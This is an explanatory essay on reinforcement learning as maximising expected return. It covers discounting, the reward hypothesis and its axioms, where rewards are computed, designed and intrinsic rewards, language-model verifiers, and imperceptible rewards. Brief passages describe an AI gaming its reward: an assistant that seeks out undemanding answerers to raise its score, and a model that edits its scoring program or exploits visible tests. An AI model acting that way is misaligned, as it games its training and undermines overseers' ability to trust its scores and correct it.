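# Reinforcement learning as maximising expected return: what the definition assumes and how well it describes training algorithms

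## What the definition says and the three ways it is used

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores for its own behaviour, without being shown the right action. The program tries an action and receives a score, and a learning algorithm then changes the program so that it does better next time. Stanford University's course notes *RL Basics* list robotics, games, autonomous driving, recommendation and the later stages of training language models among the applications of reinforcement learning.

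Reinforcement learning draws on two older traditions. The word "reinforcement" comes from psychology. Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner taught cats and pigeons to unlock boxes and play games using only rewards, as Anne Collins recounts in her 2024 article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The mathematics goes back to Richard Bellman, who in the 1950s worked out how to make a series of decisions when each one affects the next.

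The usual definition of reinforcement learning, which follows Bellman's approach, is learning to act so as to maximise the expected sum of rewards. In lecture slides for the University of Texas at Austin, Knox defines it a little more carefully as the attempt to find a policy that maximises expected return.

### The loop and the formula

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new observation, and a single number, the reward, scores the step.

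Murphy (2025), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, simplifies this general loop with two assumptions. The first is that the environment has a state, possibly hidden from the agent, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The second is that the observation reveals this state. The result is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. A chess position is nearly a state in this sense, because how the players reached it hardly affects what can happen next, but a poker player's own hand is not, because the other players' cards also affect the outcome.

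A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. In current practice it is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters. Following a policy from some starting point produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. The return is the sum of these rewards, often with later rewards given less weight. Each step of delay then multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. A reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight when γ = 0.9 and about a thousandth when γ = 0.5.

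Chance enters through the starting state, through the policy's own choices and through the environment's responses, so the same policy can earn different returns on different attempts. The definition therefore takes the average, weighting each possible return by its probability:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here π is the policy, E is the expectation, and J(π) is the policy's expected return. The policy's expected return from a particular state is that state's value, and the value function assigns a value to every state. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes J as the average of these values over the possible starting states.

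### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then receives a reward at each of three steps. The safe choice gives a reward of 1 at every step. The gamble gives 0 at the first two steps, then either 8 or 0 at the third, with equal probability.

With γ = 0.9, the safe choice has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The gamble can give a reward only at the third step, where rewards are multiplied by 0.81. A 50% chance of 8 has an expected value of 4, so the gamble's expected return is higher, at 4 × 0.81 = 3.24. With γ = 0.5, the safe choice has the higher expected return.

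| Discount factor γ | Safe choice | Gamble | Higher expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | gamble |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 3.24 | gamble |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.00 | safe choice |

The switch happens at a γ of about 0.77. The payments and the odds are the same in every row, so whoever sets γ partly decides what counts as good behaviour, even if they chose it only to make training run more smoothly.

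The example also separates three quantities that people tend to call "reward". At γ = 0.9, a gambler who wins gets a reward of 8 at the last step and a return of 6.48 over the attempt. The expected return at the outset was 3.24, which no single attempt yields, because the gamble returns either 6.48 or nothing.

Values can also be worked out backwards, because the return from any step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next. Just before the coin lands, the gambler's position is worth 4. One step earlier it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and at the start 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. Many learning algorithms use this recursion. A policy that mixes the two options, gambling with probability p, has J = 2.71 + 0.53p. This is highest when p = 1, so at this discount factor the best policy always gambles.

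In language model training, the sum in the formula often has only one term. The policy is the model, the prompt is the state, and many implementations treat the entire answer as a single action with a single score. Lambert notes that practitioners set γ to 1 here because they care about the whole answer rather than separate words. With one action per answer, the return is that action's score, and the average score over a batch of sampled answers is an estimate of J.

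### A measure, a thesis and a description

The formula does three different jobs in the literature, and arguments about reinforcement learning often slip from one to another without notice.

The definition's most modest use is to compare policies. In lecture notes from the Rényi Institute, a mathematics institute in Budapest, one policy is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high in every state. This gives only a partial order, because two policies can't be ranked if each does better from a different state. J makes any two policies comparable by averaging their values over starting states, but the ranking then depends on how often each starting state occurs.

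A measure is not true or false, so no experiment on learning algorithms could refute this use. A case would count against it if the measure ranked policies in an order that the people concerned, on reflection, reject. Someone who needs at least 1 by the end of the third step would not want a gamble that leaves them with nothing half the time, whatever its average. There are other measures for such people. Recht (2026), in *Should Have Known Better*, a blog post accompanying his graduate seminar, describes three ways to judge a decision-maker who plays repeated rounds against an opponent. If the opponent moves at random, one can maximise the expected score. If the opponent follows a fixed plan, one can maximise the score against the best play it could make. Or one can minimise regret, the gap between the score achieved and the score of a comparison strategy that knew something about the opponent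 in advance. In his example, a player guesses which of two colours the opponent has in mind. Random guessing gets about half the rounds right, which is poor compared with a player who knows the whole sequence. But if that comparison player must name one colour throughout, and the colours come up equally often, they also get half right, so random guessing has no regret.

The second use of the formula is far more ambitious, as an account of what goals are. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace it to a statement of Sutton's from 2004. They point out that if one also accepts John McCarthy's view that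 intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. They distinguish the reward hypothesis from the later "reward is enough" hypothesis of Silver and colleagues (2021), on which intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The later hypothesis is about what intelligence is for rather than what a goal is, so one could accept either and doubt the other.

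Bowling and colleagues make the vague phrase "well thought of" precise by defining a goal as a set of preferences over histories (whole sequences of observations and actions), including gambles between histories. The hypothesis then says that for any such preferences, some reward function and discount function rank policies in the same order. The discount can vary from step to step, so that one formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. Because the hypothesis claims that these functions exist, a counterexample has to be a coherent goal that no reward function of the permitted kind reproduces. Whether such a goal exists depends on a handful of axioms about preference. A badly chosen reward function is not evidence against the hypothesis, and neither is a designer's failure to find the right one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*,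 count the hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the modern field.

The third use of the definition is to describe what algorithms and trained systems actually do. People write that an algorithm maximises expected return, or that a trained system maximises reward. These are two separate claims, with different evidence for each.

The claim about algorithms can be checked with mathematics and small experiments. One can derive the change that the algorithm makes to the policy and check whether it points in a direction that raises J, or run the algorithm on a problem small enough to solve exactly and compare the result with the solution. The claim can fail in ordinary practice. When Mnih and colleagues trained a deep network to play Atari games from screen pixels, they clipped every reward to lie between −1 and 1. In the worked example, the same clipping reduces the prize from 8 to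 1 and the gamble's expected return at γ = 0.9 from 3.24 to about 0.41. An algorithm that learned flawlessly from the clipped rewards would therefore take the safe option, worth 2.71, even though the gamble has the higher expected return under the original rewards. The algorithm would still maximise the expected return of the clipped reward, but the description then holds only relative to a reward that the engineers altered to make learning work.

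That reply, if always allowed, could defend any description. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh note that in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero. The same is true of any constant reward, at least when the agent's choices cannot change the length of the attempt. So the claim that a system maximises reward rules out no behaviour unless someone specifies the reward before looking at the behaviour.

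Once the reward is fixed, the claim that trained systems pursue reward can be tested. During training, the reward usually arrives together with other things, such as a coin on the screen or a satisfied user. A tester can separate the reward from whatever accompanied it and see which one the system pursues. The results are evidence about that claim, which some researchers reject outright, but not about whether expected return is a good measure or whether the reward hypothesis is true. The inference "it is a reinforcement learner, so by definition it wants reward" fails because it treats the measure the trainers used as a finding about the system they trained.

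### Objective or procedure

Part of the trouble lies in defining a family of methods by what they are supposed to achieve rather than by what they do. Ben Recht, who works on machine learning and control at the University of California, Berkeley, bases a definition of the second kind on Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that animals tend to repeat behaviour that had satisfying results. In his definition, reinforcement learning is, in substance, getting external validation and then adjusting. This involves no sum of rewards, discounting or averaging over chance. His earlier slides, *reinforcement learning through the optimization lens*, defined reinforcement learning differently, as the study of using past data to manipulate a dynamical system better in future. Recht remarked there that this describes control theory.

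*Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL*, an online note by Damek Davis, shows how little the procedure needs. Davis takes an ordinary optimisation problem and sets up a probability distribution over candidate solutions. The procedure draws some candidates, scores them, shifts the distribution so that high scorers become more likely, and repeats. This is still recognisably reinforcement learning, even though there are no states and nothing unfolds over time.

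One objection to the procedural definition is that it is too broad. Lambert conceded in an earlier essay, *Clarifying RL*, that "act, learn, repeat" describes any machine-learning system that its owners keep updating, such as a news feed. A second objection comes from the study of animals. In *The Mechanical and the Rational* (2017), Tom Cunningham recalls that psychologists began with a simple law, that the more often an animal is rewarded for doing something the more often it does it, and then had to add exceptions for context, extinction, intermittent reward and more. He thinks that when circumstances change, animals more often do what is optimal than what the law implies. The two accounts can predict different behaviour, as in the worked example, where the safe choice is rewarded on every attempt and the gamble on half of them. A learner that tracked only how often it was rewarded would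 play safe, while a maximiser with γ = 0.9 would gamble. Cunningham argues that explanations based on what is optimal hold up better across many cases, and he grants that there are exceptions.

Still, the procedural definition has one clear advantage for anyone asking what these algorithms do, because it leaves open whether adjusting after feedback maximises anything. The definition by objective appears to settle that question in advance. Some teachers use neither definition. In *Introduction to RL*, the opening lecture of a Stanford course, Brunskill (2026) describes reinforcement learning only as learning from experience or data to make good decisions under uncertainty, a description that mentions neither reward nor expectation.

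In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "reinforcement learning" more broadly than most of the field. His key and almost only assumption is that the objective takes the form of numerical rewards which the algorithm actually receives. He also counts internal operations, such as allocating memory or forming a representation of the input, as actions. For him, supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, is then a special case where the information the algorithm receives does not depend on its behaviour, so it has no need to explore and its trainers can reuse old data. An image classifier, for example, is a reinforcement learner whose reward is its accuracy. A designer's wish that is never turned into a number falls outside the category, even if the designer can state it clearly in words.

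## Where the reward is computed

Christiano requires only that the algorithm receive its objective as numbers. In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the environment produces those numbers. This description fits a board game with a referee, but it fits an animal in a forest less well, because the forest doesn't produce numerical rewards.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, treat the reward as external to the agent by convention. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. They draw the agent's boundary well inside the body, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The body presumably computes the reward as well, but the reward has to lie outside the agent because it defines the task.

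The rule is about control, not knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its actions lead to rewards and still face a hard problem, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. Later in the textbook, Sutton and Barto add that reward is more like a signal inside an animal's brain than like an object or event outside it. On this usage, when an animal tastes a sweet berry, the reward is the signal that some part of its brain produces, not the berry itself.

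Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, redraw the usual reinforcement learning diagram, which places the "critic" that scores behaviour in the outside world. They call that placement seriously misleading for anyone who wants to apply the theory to animals. Their version divides an organism into a part that makes decisions, which is the agent in the technical sense, and an internal environment that contains the critic (in an animal, for example, the dopamine system). Every reward then comes from inside the organism but outside the agent, so they see little use in classifying rewards as internal or external.

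### Goldberg's objection

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, argues in an online note that the convention puts the reward in the wrong place. In his view, the world only changes state, and a change of state is not in itself good or bad. Something has to translate it into a reward, and he concludes that this translation happens inside the agent.

Even a video game with a score on the screen fits his description. The game keeps the score in its memory, and a few lines of code outside the game compute the reward as the change in score over each step. Whoever wrote that code could have used the number of lives left instead, which would have changed the task without changing the game.

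Goldberg concedes that current algorithms would run unchanged if everyone adopted his picture. An update rule takes the reward as a number and does the same arithmetic whether the agent or the environment computed it, so no training run could show which picture is right. His picture does change what a description of an environment should contain. Under it, a maze alone does not define a task, and two agents with different evaluative processes can have different tasks in the same maze.

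The natural reply is Sutton and Barto's reason for treating the reward as computed outside the agent. If the evaluative process is part of the agent, the agent may be able to rewrite it. An agent that can rewrite its reward has no fixed task, because it could give itself the top score at every step whatever it did.

This reply works against a learner that can set its reward at will, but Goldberg's conclusion does not require such a learner. Hunger is part of a person, yet a hungry person cannot decide to stop being hungry. Most of the dispute is about what "agent" means. Goldberg is right if it means the whole organism, and Singh and colleagues agree with him, while Sutton and Barto are right if it means the part that chooses actions.

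The word "arbitrarily" remains a problem, because control over one's rewards comes in degrees. People can learn to like coffee, for example, though they can't simply stop liking sugar. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, studies an intermediate case in artificial agents, where an agent learns its reward function while optimising for it. The usual design separates these into two stages. Such an agent can't simply choose its reward, but its actions may affect the evidence it gets about what the reward is. For instance, an assistant that learns its goals by asking people questions could get more reward by asking whoever is likely to give an undemanding answer. Calling the reward external does not prevent this kind of influence, so the assistant's task is fixed only if its trainers prevent it.

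### When the designer's own reward is the wrong one

Wherever an artificial agent's reward is computed, a person usually wrote the function that computes it from observations and actions. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) objects that most research assumes a meaningful reward signal at every moment in every environment. He argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if someone has to define a reward function before an agent can enter each new environment.

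The standard textbook advice is to reward the desired result and nothing else. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program should get a reward for winning and none for taking pieces, since it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose the game. But the same book describes a case where rewarding the desired result directly failed. Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola wanted a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the altitude it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, and it did not learn in flights of realistic length. It learned best when they instead rewarded it at every one-second step for a combination of the rising air's speed and acceleration, although their goal was still altitude.

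Singh and colleagues turn this practice into a definition. Take an agent with a particular learning algorithm, a set of candidate reward functions r, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime. For each candidate, let the agent live and learn in sampled environments with r as its reward, and score each life h with F. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

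r* = argmax over r of E[ F(h) ]

The learning algorithm affects what happens in h, so a slow learner and a fast one can have different optimal rewards for the same fitness function in the same environments.

Their first experiment shows how far r* can be from F. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it is not hungry adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalised a hungry agent by 0.05 if it was also thirsty and by only 0.01 if it was not, so it rewarded drinking, which F does not. Fitness depended heavily on the size of this difference. It peaked at 0.04, and some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

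The agent used Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimate of the expected return for each action in each state. Given unlimited experience, it could have learned that drinking leads to eating without a reward for drinking. The extra reward helped because the agent's lifetime was finite. The reward function encoded the fact that water matters, which was true in every environment, and the agent had to learn where the water was.

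A second experiment produced something like curiosity. In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. An intrinsic reward has a similar effect on an artificial agent, for example by scoring novelty or how fast the agent is learning. Singh and colleagues gave their agent two boxes to open and a life of 20,000 steps, with food in the boxes only during the second half. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty if it had just opened a box. Agents with this reward spent the first half opening empty boxes and were ready when the food arrived. Agents rewarded only for fitness still had to learn that boxes contain food.

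In both experiments the researchers selected reward functions by trying every candidate on a list. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, leave the selection to a simulated population. Each agent inherits a slightly mutated copy of its parent's reward function, learns to earn more of that reward during its life, and dies of old age or hunger. The researchers can vary the conditions to see which rewards evolve.

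Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a human designer should give an agent a reward other than the designer's own when the agent is limited, for instance in how far ahead it plans or in what it can perceive. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A single worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees a worm only when standing on it and does not remember where it has looked.

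The designer's own reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. The alternative that came out best in a computer search gave a weight of only 0.147 to eating. It gave a weight of 0.989 to a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0 for repeating an action at once and 0.9 after ten steps. Sorg and colleagues ran each agent for 200,000 steps, 200 times over, and counted worms:

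| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Best alternative reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird with the designer's own reward did far worse than one that moved at random. It probably got stuck because, after eating a worm, it knew of only one place where food turned up. It kept returning to that corridor, the only one where the next worm could not be. The alternative reward made the bird restless, which partly made up for its lack of memory. With that reward, it got about 65% as many worms as a bird that could keep track of its search.

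In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Using a reward other than the designer's helped most at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference to a bird that could not plan, because that bird acted at random under any reward. It also made no difference to a bird that could plan eight steps ahead, which was the most this grid ever required. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent would never do better with a reward other than the designer's.

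There is some evidence, though from very small worlds, that a reward chosen this way can also work in an environment it was not chosen for. For a grid with a dark room where the bird lost track of its position, the search found a reward that made the bird avoid places it could not predict well. In another grid, with a powerful fan, the bird earned 0.0782 worms per step with the same reward, compared with 0.0806 with a reward tuned to that grid and 0.0335 with the designer's own reward.

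In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy see the same mixture of goals as a source of trouble. They argue that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what people believe will help them get it. The thirst penalty treats a means as an end in this way. If thirst did not prevent eating, an agent with that penalty would still make needless trips to the water. Sutton and Barto make a similar point about food. Evolution gave animals a taste for certain foods because they cannot measure nutrition directly, and that taste can harm them in surroundings unlike those of their ancestors. There is therefore a good case for using a different reward when the designer knows the agent's weakness and can test the result against the original goal, as Sorg and colleagues did by counting worms. The experiments did not measure the risk of using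 one without that test.

### Reward and stored value

Reward and value are easy to confuse because both are numbers attached to situations. The gambler's position had a value just before the coin landed, although the gambler had not yet received any reward. An agent usually has to learn such values, and its learning algorithm keeps revising its estimates of them, so the estimates belong inside the agent even under Sutton and Barto's convention.

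A designer who believes a chess position is promising could add a reward for reaching it or raise the program's initial estimate of its value. Sutton and Barto recommend the second. If the belief is wrong, the program can correct its estimate from experience, but an added reward would permanently change the task.

A learner needs feedback on its actions, but it need not store any values. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and another does so on 20%. A learner that stores values keeps a running average of each lever's reward and pulls the lever with the higher average. These averages approach 0.8 and 0.2. Another learner stores only its tendency to pull each lever and strengthens that tendency whenever a pull is rewarded. It will also usually end up pulling the better lever, but it never estimates either lever's average reward.

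Some neuroscientists, including Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, argue that animals may learn and choose without internal values of this sort. The idea is hard to dismiss because, in the lever example, a researcher who watches only the choices sees much the same behaviour from both learners. Brain activity that rises with the value of an option may also rise with the strength of the tendency to choose it. Adding a new option would help to tell the learners apart. If both are offered a guaranteed reward of 0.5 instead of a pull, the learner with stored values can immediately compare it with 0.8, while the other has no stored value to compare it with.

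However, signals of reward have long been known to act as rewards themselves. An animal will learn a new response that produces only a tone if the tone used to come before food. Singh and colleagues describe how a learned value function would explain this. In their account, the tone has value because it predicts reward, and the agent learns to bring about situations with value. A learner that changes only when food arrives would not learn from the tone alone. The finding is good evidence that animals store predictions of some kind, but weaker evidence that they store a value for every option, since an animal could predict how well things are going in general and still choose by tendency alone.

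Sutton (2022) includes internal evaluation in what he calls the common model of the intelligent agent, which he presents as widely held across psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience. These fields may agree on the model because it is useful to all of them, and their agreement does not establish what is in an animal's head.

### The score in language-model training

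When a language model is trained on mathematics problems, a separate program called a verifier computes the reward. The network receives a problem and generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the answer is complete, the verifier compares the answer's final line with the known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Where no program can check the answer, trainers often use a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's judgements to predict which answers they would prefer.

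The score then goes to the training program. Suppose the network has answered the same problem eight times and got it right twice, so the average score is 0.25. In a simple scheme, each answer's weight is its score minus the average, which is 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. For each answer, the program works out which change to the network's parameters would make that answer more likely and multiplies the change by the answer's weight. It then adds up the results. The scheme stores no value for any particular answer, so it resembles the learner that keeps only tendencies.

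The score does not have to enter the network as an input during this process. The network takes in tokens, and it has finished its answer before the verifier runs. The score then only changes the network's parameters slightly. Sutton and Barto's convention fits well, because the verifier is outside the network. Goldberg's picture fits only if we count the verifier and the training program as parts of the agent, and a company releases the model without either.

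The model can observe its reward, or something close to it, when the training set-up puts that information in its context. In a multi-step programming task, for example, it may run tests on its own code and read the results before submitting. These results in effect reveal the reward in advance if the same tests determine the final score, but they are only evidence about the reward if the score comes from hidden tests. Trainers can also put the score of one attempt into the prompt for the next.

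A model may also know how its trainers score it without seeing any score, because the prompt describes the marking scheme or its training data described similar ones. The convention allows this knowledge. It no longer holds when the model can edit the scoring program, since the model can then change its reward directly.

Some training methods have a language model grade its own answers. If the grader is a frozen copy, the reward stays external, because nothing the trained model does can change the copy. If the model and the grader share the same parameters, each update to the model also changes the grader. The model still can't choose its reward, but the reward function that defines its task changes as it learns.

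### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

In all these cases the learning algorithm receives the reward, even when the network does not. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) examines what happens when the learning algorithm does not receive it. Its everyday example is a woman in Dominica who gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation. She wants to save a life in Africa and will probably never find out whether she did.

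If the reward can depend on hidden facts without restriction, learning can be impossible. Kosoy gives an example with a starting state worth 0.5, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. One of two actions always leads to the good state and the other to the bad state, but the agent does not know which is which, and it observes the same thing whatever it does. With γ = 0.9 and each possibility equally likely, its expected return is 5. An agent that knew the right action would get 9.5. More experience cannot reduce this gap, even though none of the agent's actions are irreversible.

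Replacing the hidden reward with the expected reward given what the agent has observed hides the problem instead of fixing it. The expected return of every policy stays the same, but the expected reward in the example is always 0.5, so the best achievable total also becomes 5 and the agent appears to lose nothing by its ignorance.

Kosoy's own solution restricts what a reward may depend on. She describes a situation entirely by the probabilities of what the agent would observe under each possible course of action, and calls this description an instrumental state. Two situations that the agent could not tell apart by any experiment are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. She also requires the reward to vary continuously and to be linear in probability, so that an even mixture of two states has a reward halfway between theirs.

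She then proves that for every reward function of this kind there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward in the state where the experiment began. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a rule that turns what the agent saw into a number, the result. Conversely, every such experiment with a bounded result defines a reward function of this kind.

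The experiment may interfere with the agent's goal. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and uses levers to control machinery that shapes scrap metal inside a closed box. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery jerk and ruin whatever it has made. To have any paperclips, the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from occasional looks.

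Kosoy also treats a simpler case, in which the agent sees the state of the world but does not know the reward for it. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight may be able to tell the metals apart by sight but not know which is heavier, so it has to weigh some. She proves that as the discount factor approaches 1, a suitable policy loses less and less compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Her upper bound on this loss is higher when the experiments take longer.

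Sutton and Barto, like Goldberg, assume that some process produces a number at each step, but he disagrees with them about whether that process is inside or outside the agent. Kosoy's paperclip agent has a definite reward while the shutter is closed, even if nothing inside or outside the agent is computing it.

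## Which goals a sum of rewards can express

Kosoy's results assume a given reward function. People rarely have one for what they want, but they can usually compare outcomes. According to the reward hypothesis, some reward and discount always match such comparisons. Bowling and colleagues proved that this is true only if the comparisons meet five conditions. Most goals that critics offer as counterexamples violate one of them.

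### From preferences to rewards

The comparisons are between lotteries, each of which yields one of several histories with known probabilities. A single certain history also counts as a lottery. The first four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is equally happy with both. Someone who has no view on how apples compare with bananas violates it, but someone who likes them equally does not.

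Transitivity rules out circular preferences. It means that a person who likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, also likes an apple at least as much as chocolate.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one is preferred. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same bias. The first coin yields the apple on heads, the second yields the banana on heads, and both yield chocolate on tails. Under independence, the person picks the first coin whatever the bias is.

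Continuity means that there is always a break-even point. If someone ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, then some weighted coin toss between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to them as the banana. A person who would not risk death for any rise in salary, however small the chance, breaks this axiom.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be given a number, its utility u, so that people rank lotteries by average utility. If we set the apple's utility at 1 and the chocolate's at 0, and the break-even coin gives the apple 70% of the time, then the banana's utility is 0.7. Psychologists have found that people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is a separate matter from what the goal is.

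Utilities attach to whole histories, whereas rewards attach to steps. There is an easy way to get from one to the other. Let the reward for a step t after a history h be the amount by which the step raises utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole history. So the first four axioms guarantee a reward, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. For instance, someone who likes variety gets less reward from an apple if they have just eaten one. The four axioms allow this dependence because they treat each history as a single prize and don't constrain how its value relates to the value of its parts.

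The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, supplies that condition. Take two possible futures A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The axiom requires the difference in value between t-then-A and t-then-B to be γ(t) times the difference between A and B, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may vary with the step. Bowling and colleagues state this purely as a preference between lotteries:

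1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A

The sign ~ means that the person is equally happy with either side. When γ(t) = 1, both sides are fair coin tosses. Suppose a coin toss will send someone to a concert or a film, and they must choose beforehand which one will follow a dull bus ride. The axiom requires them not to care, even if they much prefer the concert, because the chance of a bus ride is the same either way and they lose nothing by waiting.

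From the five axioms it takes one line to reach the main result. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, call the utility of a single step its reward r(t), and let A be any history h and B the empty history. The axiom then becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the recursion that gave the value of the gambler's position in the worked example, except that the discount can now differ from step to step. The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a reward and a discount of this form exist, where the reward depends only on the current step.

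The person's preferences determine the discount and, up to a positive scale factor, the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, but adding 1 to every reward makes long histories more attractive relative to short ones.

Finally, a preference between histories has to become a preference between policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, beyond some length, its histories are always at least as good. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which restates their result, notes that the preference may switch back and forth for a long time before it settles. It may also never settle. If one policy's running total alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever while another's alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, neither policy is at least as good as the other. Complete preferences over histories therefore do not guarantee complete preferences over policies.

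So far the histories have consisted of the agent's own observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues call goals over such histories subjective, because the agent could compute its reward from what it observes. They call goals objective when they belong to a designer who observes something different. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot may care about a room that the robot cannot see into. The theorem still holds if we apply the axioms to the owner's observations. The owner then sends the robot its rewards, which may differ between steps that look identical to the robot.

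### The same action in both states

The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary goals. Suppose a delivery robot spends alternate minutes in two corridors, X and Y, starting in X, and keeps either left or right in each. Its owner wants it to use the same side in both corridors, so that people know where to walk, but does not mind which side. No reward that depends only on the corridor and the side can make this the robot's goal.

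If the robot keeps to side a in X and side b in Y, its return is

V(a, b) = [ r(X, a) + γ r(Y, b) ] / (1 − γ²)

The returns satisfy V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left), because both sides contain the same four rewards. Suppose the two uniform policies are both optimal, with return M. The returns of the two mixed policies then add up to 2M, and neither can exceed M, so each equals M. Any reward that makes both uniform policies optimal therefore makes the mixed policies, which are bad, optimal too.

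Letting the two good policies differ in value would not help, because each would still need a higher value than both mixed policies. That is impossible if the values of the good pair and the mixed pair have the same sum.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of counterexample with the opposite goal, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. Its everyday example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Abel and colleagues also proved that a reward still cannot express some such goals even if the designer can also choose the discount or the environment's transition probabilities.

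To see how common the problem is, they drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the proportion that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Their test runs quickly even on larger problems and finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. But random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, so we can't infer from this experiment how often a real designer would meet the problem.

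Abel and colleagues also describe a case where the designer wants the agent to take a particular action in a state it never reaches. No reward can express this goal, because what a policy would do in that state doesn't affect its return. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by treating two policies as equally good if they always produce the same histories.

Whether a reward can express a goal depends on what counts as expressing it. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that if the goal is a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists, such as a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment. A reward that identifies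 the best policy but misranks the rest could therefore lead an imperfect learner to a bad one.

The standard reply to the corridor example is to enlarge the state. If the state also records which side the robot used last, the owner can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses that side again and 0 otherwise. The robot then does best by choosing a side and keeping to it. The number of states rises from two to five, with one for the start and one for each combination of corridor and side.

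That adds few states, but the number grows fast as the state has to record more. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so twenty such facts multiply it by about a million. In the extreme case, the state is the whole history. With two observations and two actions, there are more than a million histories of ten steps. The agent is also never in the same state twice, so it can learn about one state only by treating it as similar to another. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason for studying rewards that depend only on the present step.

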